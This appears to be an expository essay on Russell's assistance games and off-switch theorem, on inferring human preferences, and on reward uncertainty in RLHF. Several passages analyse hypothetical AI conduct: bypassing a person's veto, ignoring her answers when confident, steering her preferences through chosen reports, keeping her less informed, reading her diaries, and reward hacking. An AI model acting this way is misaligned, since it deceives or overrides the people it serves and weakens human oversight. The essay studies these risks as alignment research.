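The hotel example shows roughly how much Robbie might lose by always deferring. When Robbie was rightly sure that Harriet would like the hotel, deferring lost only 0.3 on average. If the hotel is above the nightclub, and Harriet catches the mistake 49 times in 50, deferring reduces the average loss from 30 to 0.6. So the rule is worth having if there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that Robbie's model has left out something this important. Robbie's designers can make this calculation, but Robbie can't,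 because its model gives the nightclub zero probability.

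## Whether human behaviour can tell a machine what people want

Robbie built its model of Harriet by watching what she does, and it couldn't allow for the nightclub because the model left out noise. Russell's third principle makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about human preferences, and the rest of his proposal depends on that principle. If Robbie can't work out from Harriet's behaviour what she wants, its uncertainty helps her little, because whatever she does will either leave it as unsure as before or make it confident in a wrong answer.

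### Telling preferences from mistakes

Suppose Harriet stops the line every evening. She may want a clean river and be good at getting what she wants. She may want acid in the river and be so perverse that she always does the opposite of what would get it. Or she may want nothing in particular and stop the line out of habit. All three explanations predict that she will stop the line every evening.

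In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her biases and slips. Robbie sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any R is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever R is. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that Robbie can predict everything Harriet will do.

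Robbie can't rule out a large loss by being cautious either. Suppose it can make up to 90 boxes of paperclips, and the boxes are worth either 1 each or −1 each to Harriet. If Robbie makes n boxes, it falls short of the best result by 90 − n when they are worth 1 and by n when they are worth −1. The two shortfalls add up to 90, so in one case Robbie loses at least 45, half of the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that gives the same bound for any policy when the reward function could be anything.

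Scientists who face many theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest. The title of the paper refers to this rule, Occam's razor, and its main result is that the rule fails here. These four accounts of Harriet all fit everything she does:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| A clean river, a profitable factory and so on | Sensibly, with ordinary human biases |
| The reverse of all that | As an ordinary person with the opposite wants would |
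| Nothing | She behaves as she does regardless |
| To do, at each moment, exactly what she does | Perfectly |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every account has to reproduce Harriet's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The last two accounts add only a few lines to that description, which puts them among the simplest. The second of these two is the first with two minus signs added, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

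Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the first account is longer than the last two, because it must say exactly how biased Harriet is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of a person would have to record how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true account is very short.

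The result is less alarming in terms of Bayes' rule. Two accounts that predict the same behaviour keep the same relative odds however much evidence comes in. If Robbie starts out thinking Harriet is a thousand times more likely to be an ordinary person than a reversed one, it will still think so after watching her for a century. Designers can therefore rule out the absurd accounts at the start, and no evidence will bring them back. But the designers have to do this themselves, because Robbie can't learn from Harriet's behaviour which accounts to rule out.

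Armstrong and Mindermann call what the designers must add "normative assumptions", because these define what counts as acting sensibly. They think people share such assumptions, since people often agree about each other's mistakes. The usual assumption in this field, that people make random errors and make fewer of them when more is at stake, is too simple. Suppose Harriet resolves every January to leave work at six, and then stays late nine evenings in ten. If Robbie assumes that she chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(V), where V is its value to her, it will conclude that staying late is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than going home. If Robbie's model allowed for people who give too much weight to immediate concerns, it could conclude that she wants to go home and keeps failing to.

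Russell told 80,000 Hours in 2020 that it is important "to distinguish between what we do and what we prefer". He gave the example of people using fossil fuels and making the Earth less habitable, which isn't what they prefer, and he hoped machines could help them notice the difference. He also said a machine could build a general prior from what people have written, including novels, and refine it for each person it meets. He compared this to watching a man withdraw money from a cash machine. If the man steps back and does it all again in front of a camera, you realise he is acting in a film.

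More observation settles the case of the actor because the watcher already assumes that people act for ordinary human reasons. A machine can't get that assumption from novels, because writing a novel is also human behaviour that the machine has to interpret. So the third principle needs a supplement, because behaviour can be the main source of information about preferences only for a machine that starts with some idea of what a sensible person is like.

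How serious that problem is depends on how fine a distinction the machine has to make. It seems safe enough to assume that people don't systematically defeat their own purposes, and from that Robbie could infer that Harriet doesn't want to be poisoned. It is harder to find a safe assumption that would settle whether her late evenings show devotion or weakness of will. People disagree about such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people gave different answers about what was rational in the same experiment, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

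### A machine with reason not to learn

Robbie must also have a reason to find out what Harriet wants. Good's theorem gives it one only if it maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule, and Neth doubts that real machines will meet either condition.

Designers might reasonably want a machine that gives extra weight to the worst possible outcomes, as many people do. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for this. In one version, a probability p of reaching a better result counts only as p². Suppose a hotel is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to Harriet, and Robbie can read a hint that is right three times in four. An ordinary Robbie would read the hint and book only if it was favourable, which is worth 2.5 on average.

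The risk-averse Robbie would also book after a favourable hint, since that is worth −10 + (3/4)² × 20 = 1.25 by its reckoning. But before it reads the hint, it sees a 1/8 chance of ending up with −10, a 1/2 chance of 0 and a 3/8 chance of 10. It values this at

−10 + (7/8)² × 10 + (3/8)² × 10 = −0.94.

Robbie doesn't read the hint because it can predict that a misleading hint might cause it to make a bad booking, while ignoring the hint and booking nothing is worth 0.

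Neth also doubts that a machine can be relied on to update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating by Bayes' rule is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of difficult problems, and even approximating it can be NP-hard. A machine is also a physical object that can malfunction, and a sufficiently advanced one would presumably know this. If Robbie thinks it might draw the wrong conclusion from what Harriet tells it, it may expect to do better by ignoring her. Russell told 80,000 Hours about a related gap in the usual theory, which treats a machine's program as separate from the world it acts on, even though a machine could get somebody to change its chips.

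Despite these points, the off-switch theorem's conclusion still holds if Harriet never makes a mistake and her decision takes effect automatically. Deferring is then at least as good as acting alone whatever U turns out to be, so even the risk-averse Robbie loses nothing by deferring and needn't update on anything. Neth acknowledges that the result depends on whether her decision takes effect automatically. His argument applies when Robbie hears her opinion and then decides for itself, or when her signal might be wrong.

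Benavoli and colleagues reply that an approximate version of Bayes' rule is much better than none. They simulated 1,000 people, each of whom gave a robot 30 noisy choices to learn from. Robots that used three different approximations behaved much alike, and all of them sometimes deferred, while a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues concede that how a machine should keep updating when its whole picture of the world may have to change is still an open problem.

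### Signals that mislead

In a second argument, Neth assumes that Robbie meets all of Good's conditions but that Harriet's answer may not reflect what she wants. Robbie may mishear her. She may be lying, perhaps for strategic reasons, or deceiving herself.

Take the hotel that could be worth anything from −10 to 90, and let ε be the probability that her answer is the wrong one. There is a 0.9 probability that she would like the hotel, by 45 on average, and a 0.1 probability that she would dislike it, by 5 on average. Deferring is worth

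0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Booking without asking is worth 40, so Robbie should do it if ε is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent. The same calculation for the other hotels shows how quickly the tolerance for error falls as Robbie becomes more confident.

| Range of values Robbie thinks possible | Deferring | Booking at once | Highest error rate at which Robbie defers |
|---|---|---|---|
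| −40 to 60 | 18 − 26ε | 10 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40.5 − 41ε | 40 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49.005 − 49.01ε | 49 | 0.01% |

The calculation assumes that Harriet is as likely to be wrong about a terrible hotel as about a mediocre one. If she errs mostly when little is at stake, Robbie will tolerate more errors than the table suggests.

Neth also uses the example to calculate the value of the option to ignore Harriet, which Robbie gives up by deferring. At an error rate of 2 per cent, deferring is worth 39.68. Hearing Harriet's answer and then deciding is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Robbie would book whatever she said. If she says no, Robbie knows there is an 84 per cent chance that she really dislikes the hotel. It still books, because she would dislike the hotel by only 5 on average, and not booking would carry a 16 per cent chance of missing something worth 45.

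That is tolerable if Robbie's prior is reasonable. Neth mainly objects that people now have to worry about the prior. The off-switch game was supposed to help because nobody can write down the right utility function, but writing down the right prior over utility functions is presumably no easier. He borrows Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan and thinks that people's answers are sometimes misleading, it may go ahead without asking.

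Designers can't avoid this problem by building a machine that takes every answer at face value. As Neth points out, such a machine would be at a serious disadvantage in any task that involves people who bluff, such as the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray each other. It would also have a false model of human beings.

Benavoli and colleagues answer part of this. They prove that in an assistance game with one person, she has no incentive to lie, because the machine is trying to get her what she wants. This rules out strategic lies but not misheard answers or self-deception. Russell's reply to MIRI, that a machine should start from a weak prior, would apply here too, and would put Robbie in the first row of the table rather than the last. But it depends on the prior staying broad where it matters, and Russell has never said that his principles guarantee this. "We don't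 have that theorem," he told 80,000 Hours, saying that the three principles alone are not enough to make a system certain to be safe.

### When Harriet and Robbie know different things

Even if Harriet always says exactly what she means, she can decide badly when she can't see what Robbie sees. When she wanted some files deleted, Robbie couldn't tell her which kind of code it had, so it did best by running one kind without asking. The natural remedy is to give her more information, but in another example from Garber and colleagues, doing so makes Robbie ask her less often.

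Harriet's computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system, and Robbie has code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely. Only Robbie knows which type it has, and it can't tell Harriet. The table gives the value of running the code, which both are trying to maximise.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

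Suppose first that Harriet can see only whether her version begins with a 1 or a 2. Robbie does best by always asking. If her version begins with a 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she refuses. If it begins with a 2, she agrees and gets 3. The overall average is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If Harriet can now see the whole version number and Robbie still always asks, she refuses version 1.0 and agrees to the other two, which raises the average to 7/6. Refusing version 1.0 prevents a loss of 5 with code B but blocks a gain of 1 with code A. Robbie therefore does better to run code A without asking and to ask only about code B, which raises the average to (1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. Harriet knows more than before and makes no mistakes, but she no longer has a say in half of Robbie's actions.

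Garber and colleagues prove that more information or communication never lowers the best average payoff the two can reach together, even when it makes Robbie defer less. Robbie can also defer less when Harriet is able to tell it less.

They also consider a Harriet who draws no conclusion from Robbie's decision to ask her, which may be closer to how people behave. Robbie still asks her less in the example above. For this Harriet, better information can make the result worse, because she may then veto good plans for reasons that apply only to plans Robbie would never have brought her. A Robbie acting in her interest would then have an incentive to keep her less informed.

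Russell is one of the co-authors, so the paper is the nearest thing to his own reply. It argues that the payoff in these games may leave out some of what Harriet cares about, in which case losing her veto matters even though Robbie bypasses her only when doing so raises her payoff. It advises designers to weigh deference against the payoff rather than assume that both will rise together. The advice is sound, but following it means giving up the hope that a machine that shares Harriet's goal will always leave the decision to her.

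### Choices that people cannot make

All these games give Harriet a single utility function, so she either prefers one of any two options or values them equally. Benavoli and colleagues examine what happens without a single utility function. They treat the off-switch problem as a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message and another player acts on it. Harriet's message is a set of choices between pairs of options. Robbie uses these choices to estimate what she wants, and then acts, does nothing or defers.

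Suppose Harriet cares about her family's income and about the river, but has no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. Plan X is better than plan Y by 5 for income and worse by 4 for the river. If she has to choose, she settles on a weight w for income and 1 − w for the river, and picks X if 5w is more than 4(1 − w), that is, if w is above 4/9. If w averages 0.5 and varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks X about 71 per cent of the time. If X were better on both counts, she would pick it every time.

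Harriet has made no mistake, but if Robbie fits a single utility function to her choices, they look inconsistent. Benavoli and colleagues prove that her choices look almost exactly like those of someone who has one utility function and makes random errors, with more errors when the trade-off is harder. If Robbie is also certain of its estimate, it never defers to her, because it has nothing to gain from consulting someone it takes to be error-prone. This is again the problem of telling preferences from mistakes, and here the assumption that inconsistent choices are errors gives the wrong answer.

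Their remedy is to let Harriet say that she can't compare the two plans. Robbie then learns two utility functions and counts one option as better than another only if it is better on both. Under this rule, if Harriet is rational, no other move is better for Robbie than deferring. This guarantee is weaker than the original one. In a trade-off, neither option is better on both functions, so Robbie has no basis for choosing between them, and many of the decisions people would most like help with are trade-offs. Benavoli and colleagues expect Robbie to defer more often in practice, because two functions are harder to estimate than one.

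Russell's proposal could accommodate this change fairly easily. His mathematics assumes a complete ranking, but his three principles don't, and a machine can be as uncertain about two utility functions as about one. However, designers would have to stop forcing people to choose. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people who compare answers to train language models must usually pick one.

### Preferences that change

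In an assistance game, the human's preferences, θ, stay fixed throughout. Real preferences change, and a machine can change them. Neth notes that Good's theorem also assumes that learning doesn't change the utility function. But merely proposing the hotel might change what Harriet wants.

Suppose she cares about the river. Robbie then does best for her by stopping the line, which is worth 10 to her, while running it overnight is worth only 5.8. But a few weeks of carefully chosen morning reports could persuade her not to care, and the overnight run would then be worth 12 to her. If Robbie's objective is to satisfy whatever preferences she has at the time, it gains 2 by persuading her, even though she loses 4.2 by the preferences she started with.

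An off switch doesn't help here, because by the time Robbie runs the line, Harriet no longer wants to stop it. Neth observes that an off switch wouldn't solve the problem Russell sees in social media either.

One problem with tying Robbie to Harriet's current preferences is that people also change their minds for good reasons. Russell welcomes some of these changes. He told 80,000 Hours that in the eighteenth-century adventure stories he reads with his children, men who land on an unexplored island shoot the first animal they see. A machine tied to the preferences of 1750 would have helped them do so. Russell thinks people have since come to give more weight to animals, and he hopes they will go further.

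Russell replies that people have preferences about this too. They don't want to become feeble and dependent, so a machine that served their preferences would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. Likewise, Harriet presumably doesn't want Robbie to manage her opinions through her morning reports, and a Robbie that knew this would give her honest reports. This seems right as far as it goes, because it lets her present preferences govern how her later ones may form without preventing her preferences from changing.

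Russell himself points out the weakness, which is that people are "extremely plastic". He cites Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, in which clones raised to supply organs come to accept their fate. People who had grown up dependent on machines might not want independence, and a machine that consulted their preferences would then have no reason to protect it. Russell said he had no solution to this problem of enfeeblement, and he thought the answer lay in culture and education rather than in machine design.

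Russell had a more practical answer for software that recommends things to read or watch. He would ban reinforcement learning in such software, because a system trained that way "will try to modify you". He would also require companies to test whether their systems make people's views more extreme before releasing them. Both measures restrict the machine from outside, so they don't depend on it working out which changes a person would endorse.

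Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a formal test for manipulation, under which a machine manipulates a person when it steers her into situations where her behaviour serves her own reward function very badly. By this test, Robbie would be manipulating Harriet if it got her to sign contracts when she was exhausted. But to apply the test, Robbie must know her reward function apart from her errors, and it can't learn that from her behaviour alone. The test also doesn't obviously cover cases where Robbie changes the reward function itself.

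### More than one Harriet

So far Robbie has served only Harriet. Suppose she doesn't mind about the river, but a neighbour downstream would lose 62 from a spill. The overnight run is worth 12 to Harriet and stopping is worth 10, so if Robbie considers only her preferences, it runs the line. The neighbour's expected loss is 0.1 × 62 = 6.2. If Robbie adds up both people's utilities, it gets 12 − 6.2 = 5.8 for running the line and 10 for stopping, so it stops.

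The host of 80,000 Hours summarised how Russell, in *Human Compatible*, treats the choice between machines that are loyal to their owners and machines that serve everyone equally. If everybody has a loyal machine, the people who care least about others do best. Laws against antisocial behaviour would help, but a superintelligent machine would probably find loopholes in them, as it would in any written objective. Machines that serve everyone equally lead to what the book calls the Somalia problem, in which a machine that Harriet bought to run her factory leaves for Somalia, where people need its help more. This may be admirable, but it is hard to see why anybody would buy such a machine. According to the host, Russell concludes that it isn't obvious what to do.

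The third principle creates another difficulty. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change how she behaves, so behaviour can't reveal the scale. Armstrong and Mindermann call this harmless, which is true for one person, but the scale can decide what Robbie does when it adds two people's utilities together. If Robbie divides all the neighbour's utilities by four, the expected loss falls from 6.2 to 1.55, running the line is worth 10.45 in total, and Robbie runs it, though the neighbour has done nothing differently. Robbie can learn how each person ranks the options by watching them, but somebody has to decide how much one person's loss counts against another's gain.

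When Robbie has to weigh the preferences of several people, they have an incentive to lie, which Benavoli and colleagues had ruled out for one person. If Robbie adds up utilities, Harriet gains by exaggerating how badly she needs the overnight run, and the neighbour by exaggerating the damage. Benavoli and colleagues expect deception in such cases and leave them to future work.

Animals have preferences too, but Russell would count them only to the extent that people care about them. He told 80,000 Hours that if every organism had an equal vote, bacteria would outvote people. He also thought it hard to defend building machines that care more about animals than their makers do. He would rather people came to care more about animals and accepted the cost, such as paying $22 for a dozen eggs from hens that live natural lives. This is consistent with his first principle, but it makes the treatment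 of animals depend entirely on human opinion.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics think machines shouldn't aim to satisfy human preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a ranking of outcomes leaves out most of the content of people's values, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. They add that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. In their view, a machine should meet standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, and everyone with a stake should help set those standards.

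If Harriet hired a travel agent, she would expect the agent not to read her diaries, even if they would help in choosing a hotel. The agent needn't estimate how much she values her privacy, because the rule comes with the job. The version of Robbie that did best broke such a rule, since it read her old diaries and then booked without her. Role standards would also make it easier to deal with many people's preferences, since an agent who works for Harriet may favour her over her neighbour in some ways but not in others.

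When the host of 80,000 Hours suggested a different alternative to preferences, that machines might aim at whatever is morally right, Russell answered that he doesn't believe in an objective moral truth. If there were one, he said, it wouldn't depend on which species had built the machine, so nobody should expect it to give humans much weight. He also thought it illogical to want a machine to do what its makers don't want done. These objections are strong against having machines work out morality for themselves, but weaker against having them follow standards that people agree on, because people want those standards followed.

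Russell could also say that Harriet prefers to have her diaries left alone, and that a machine which learned her preferences well would learn this. His notion of a preference is broad enough to include almost any standard. But then Robbie has to infer the standard from what she does, which is difficult, when somebody could simply have told it. Russell himself favours stating some rules outright. In the same interview he proposed a law against machines that pretend to be human, rather than leaving machines to find out whether each person minds. He hoped that in a hundred years the law would seem as basic as the rule against killing.

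Rules are as incomplete as any other written objective. If a rule forbids Robbie to read Harriet's diaries, Robbie could still read her letters. To recognise that this is no better, Robbie needs to understand why she wanted the rule, which requires knowing something about her preferences.

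## Whether uncertainty about preferences can be built into present AI systems

In the game of paperclips and staples, Robbie had one number to learn and three possible moves, which makes the game simple enough to solve with pencil and paper. A machine that wrote software for Harriet would face far more possible preferences and thousands of possible moves. For most of a decade after Russell and his colleagues defined assistance games in 2016, researchers could solve only toy versions of them.

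### Why the games are hard to solve

An ordinary planner has to predict how its actions will change the world, but in an assistance game Robbie must also predict how its actions will change its own beliefs. If Robbie lays the first bricks of a wall, Harriet may carry on building or pull the bricks out, and either response changes the probabilities Robbie gives to different accounts of what she wants. Robbie therefore has to plan over every combination of world state and belief state. If Robbie and Harriet each have only 20 possible moves per round, five rounds can unfold in about 10 trillion ways, and each may leave Robbie with different beliefs.

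*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, shows that even a simple assistance game is hard to solve. In each round, Harriet learns what she wants and makes a move, Robbie sees the move and replies, and both see the payoff. With three moves each and 100 possible preferences, there are about 10⁴⁹ pairs of strategies. The paper gives learning algorithms that avoid searching through them all. Over many rounds, the total payoff approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have produced. The paper also proves that no algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless two classes of problem that computer scientists believe to be different (RP and NP) are the same.

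That is a limit for the worst case, and many games, including the one with paperclips and staples, are much easier. The algorithms also partly solve the coordination problem in that game, where two staples could mean "make staples" or "make paperclips". Harriet's algorithm seldom changes her strategy, which gives Robbie's algorithm time to adapt. But real people don't follow algorithms, and they seldom tell a machine the exact payoff after every round. The guarantee also assumes that Harriet's preferences don't change in response to what Robbie has done, though they may change between rounds for other reasons, so it doesn't cover a machine that changes what she wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning when her preferences can respond to Robbie's actions.

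### Building houses in Minecraft

A machine can be useful in a large assistance game without playing it perfectly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, tested this in *AssistanceZero* (2025), using a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. Harriet and Robbie build a house together, but only Harriet can see the plan. Each of the 1,100 positions in the building space can hold one of ten materials, counting air. Both players gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and both lose a point for each mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

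Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error. It easily learned to build a house when given the plan, but without the plan it built essentially nothing. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to stop placing them. Its score also depended on what the human did, which made it hard to tell which of its own moves had helped.

They then rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, with extra encouragement to place the right ones. With this change, it built 7 per cent of the house. But they warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the human from building so that it can do the work itself. The new reward leaves out the human's share of the work, which is the standard model's problem on a small scale.

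Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four things:

- the probability of each material at each position in the finished house;
- the probability of each action Harriet might take next;
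- a rough ranking of Robbie's own possible moves;
- an estimate of the points still to come.

Robbie uses these to search ahead. It tries out a move in simulation, draws a likely response from its predictions of Harriet, scores the result using its probabilities for the house, and continues from there. After many simulations it favours the moves it has explored most, which tend to be the ones that scored well. Training then adjusts the network to match the results of the search, the points scored, what Harriet did and the true plan of the house.

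The network keeps the belief manageable by storing separate probabilities for each position. A list of probabilities for every possible house would be impossibly long, but ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions make only 11,000 numbers. These are enough to calculate the expected score because the score is a sum over the blocks. Most human preferences are harder to divide this way. How much Harriet values a balcony, for example, may depend on whether there is a door to it.

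Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained in two more familiar ways. One predicted the builder's next action and acted when it was confident, much as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type. The other had further training to imitate an expert human helper. Each assistant worked with the same simulated builder on houses it had not seen in training.

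| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the builder placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also tried the assistants. Each participant built a house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero broke the others of the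 same kind.

That behaviour is a modest success for Russell's theory. The assistant accepted corrections because a broken block was evidence about a plan it couldn't observe, not because anyone had programmed it to accept them.

The comparison with other methods is less convincing. The imitator learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero could practise with simulated builders for as long as its designers liked. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran no full comparison with the method that developers use for chatbots, in which people rate single replies, because they thought raters would struggle to say whether a single step to the left was better than a jump. The game also avoids the hardest problem for Russell's proposal, which is that a machine's model may leave out something a person cares about. Robbie's probabilities can describe any house that Harriet might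 want, whereas its model left out noise when it chose the hotel above the nightclub.

### The model of the person

AssistanceZero's model of people limits what it can learn from them. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models and compared them with recordings of five people building houses. In two of the models, people play to score as many points as possible. These two predicted real players' moves badly, and the assistants trained with them did worst. The best models combined imitation of the recordings with some planning.

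*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a small example of how a wrong model can take away a person's control. Harriet and Robbie are building a shape out of four blocks, and two are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Harriet wants A, but Robbie initially assigns that a probability of only 0.3.

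Harriet puts a block at the side. Robbie assumes that she builds as she would if she were alone. Someone who wanted A would always start at the side, and someone who wanted B would do so half the time, so Robbie's probability for A becomes

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46.

This is still below one half, so Robbie puts the last block on top and completes B. If Harriet had put her block on top instead, she would have ruled out A. So no move gets her the shape she wants, however rational Robbie believes her to be.

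Robbie can solve this by assuming that Harriet considers how it will respond when she chooses her move. If she wanted B, she would put her block on top, because that can't be mistaken for a step towards A. So if she puts it at the side, she must want A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a particular class of games, where such reasoning reveals the goal in one step, one round of reasoning solves the whole game exactly.

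But if Harriet wants B and carelessly starts at the side, this Robbie builds A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the criticism that such a robot depends more on the right assumptions about people. They reply that it also responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. That seems right when people know how the robot will interpret their actions, but a new user may not know this.

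The model of the person matters just as much for chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest turning a conversation into an assistance game, in which one language model plays a user with a task, the assistant must work out the task, and a third model judges whether the assistant has accomplished it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in much this way, giving the simulated user's goal to the judges but not to the assistant.

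In one version, the simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. In another, Suh and colleagues trained the simulator on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. They then asked 283 people to compare the resulting assistants. The assistant trained with the role-player won 51 per cent of its comparisons with the original assistant, no better than chance. The one trained with the more realistic simulator won 58 per cent. Using a larger model as the role-player didn't help. Suh and colleagues think the role-player did poorly because it behaved too predictably, whereas real users skip steps, phrase things confusingly and get frustrated.

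The assistants didn't keep explicit probabilities for what the user wanted, so this approach covers only part of Russell's proposal. Developers could adopt that part most easily, because it changes what they reward without changing the machine's design.

### How language models learn from ratings

The usual way to train a language model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good replies that people have written. They then ask people which of two replies to the same request is better, and use the answers to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for differing too much from the model produced in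 the first stage.

The reward model gives each reply a score r. The usual assumption is that a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If two replies score 3 and 1, for instance, people should choose the first 88 per cent of the time. Training finds the scores that best fit the choices people made.

An ordinary reward model gives each reply a single score, with no indication of how reliable that score is. If two replies get the same score, they may be equally good, people may disagree sharply about them, or they may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The last stage of training treats all three cases alike and pushes the language model towards high scores, including those that are high only because the reward model is wrong. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a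 language model trained against an ordinary reward model improved for about 600 steps and then got worse.

Researchers have several ways of keeping a range. The simplest is to train several reward models and see how far they disagree. Suppose, in an invented example, that eight out of ten give reply A a score of 10 and the other two give it 0, while all ten give reply B a score of 7. The average favours A, by 8 to 7. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a more cautious score,

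−β ln(average of exp(−r/β)),

where a smaller β means more caution.

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 | 7 | A |
| Cautious score, β = 50 | 7.8 | 7 | A |
| Cautious score, β = 5 | 5.9 | 7 | B |
| Lowest score | 0 | 7 | B |

If the scores of ten reward models are only averaged, the ten work like a single model that gives the average score. For the same reason, the uncertain Robbie acted as if it were certain when it couldn't ask about the river. As in Lavaland, the caution comes from an added rule. Hahami and colleagues show that several rules already in use are special cases or approximations of theirs, but they offer theory rather than experiments.

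Disagreement between reward models can also be misleading. If one model scores two replies 2 and 1, and another scores them 9 and 8, both models rate the first reply higher by the same margin. But a rule based on the spread between the models' scores would treat both replies as doubtful. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures uncertainty about comparisons rather than single scores.

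Sun and colleagues instead trained one reward model to give each reply an average score and a spread, and they lowered the scores of replies with a wide spread. The language model improved for longer than with the ordinary reward model and reached a higher peak. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a reward model with built-in uncertainty substantially reduced this kind of decline.

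To test whether the spread was meaningful, Sun and colleagues reversed some of the human choices in the training data. Their model became less certain as the share of reversed choices approached one half, as it should. Beyond one half it became more certain again, but of the opposite preferences, which was the correct inference from its data. The spread can therefore help detect inconsistent evidence, but not evidence that is consistently wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed Harriet poses the same difficulty.

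Xu and colleagues come closest to building a machine that asks for help. When their reward model is unsure which of two replies is better, it refers the pair to a stronger and slower language model, not to a person. This improved the results more than referring the same number of pairs chosen at random. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, also proposes that AI judges seek further guidance when they are unsure. It points out that they would have to know what they don't know, and describes language models as "spotty at reporting their uncertainty".

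In all these methods, the range affects only training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) criticises earlier work for modelling uncertainty about preferences while learning the reward, then discarding it while training the system to act. It proposes giving less weight to unreliable rewards. Even then, the assistant that talks to Harriet normally has no reward model to consult. It may have learned to avoid replies whose rewards were uncertain, but it has no list of the things she might want and no estimate of how useful her answer to a question would be.

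### Whether assistants ask or guess

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because people usually rate one reply at a time. A rater who compares an answer with a clarifying question sees that only one of them is an answer, but doesn't see the benefit the question would bring a turn later.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle ambiguous requests and built an assistant, REVOIR, that calculates whether to ask a question. REVOIR uses a language model to list several things the user might mean and weigh how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much they would improve its response. It asks only if the improvement is worth the trouble of asking, as Robbie did about the river.

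In one test, the assistant had to prepare meals for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied only 56 to 59 per cent of this user's preferences. An assistant specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent, despite asking roughly five times as many questions. One that always asked scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an assistant finds out what people want.

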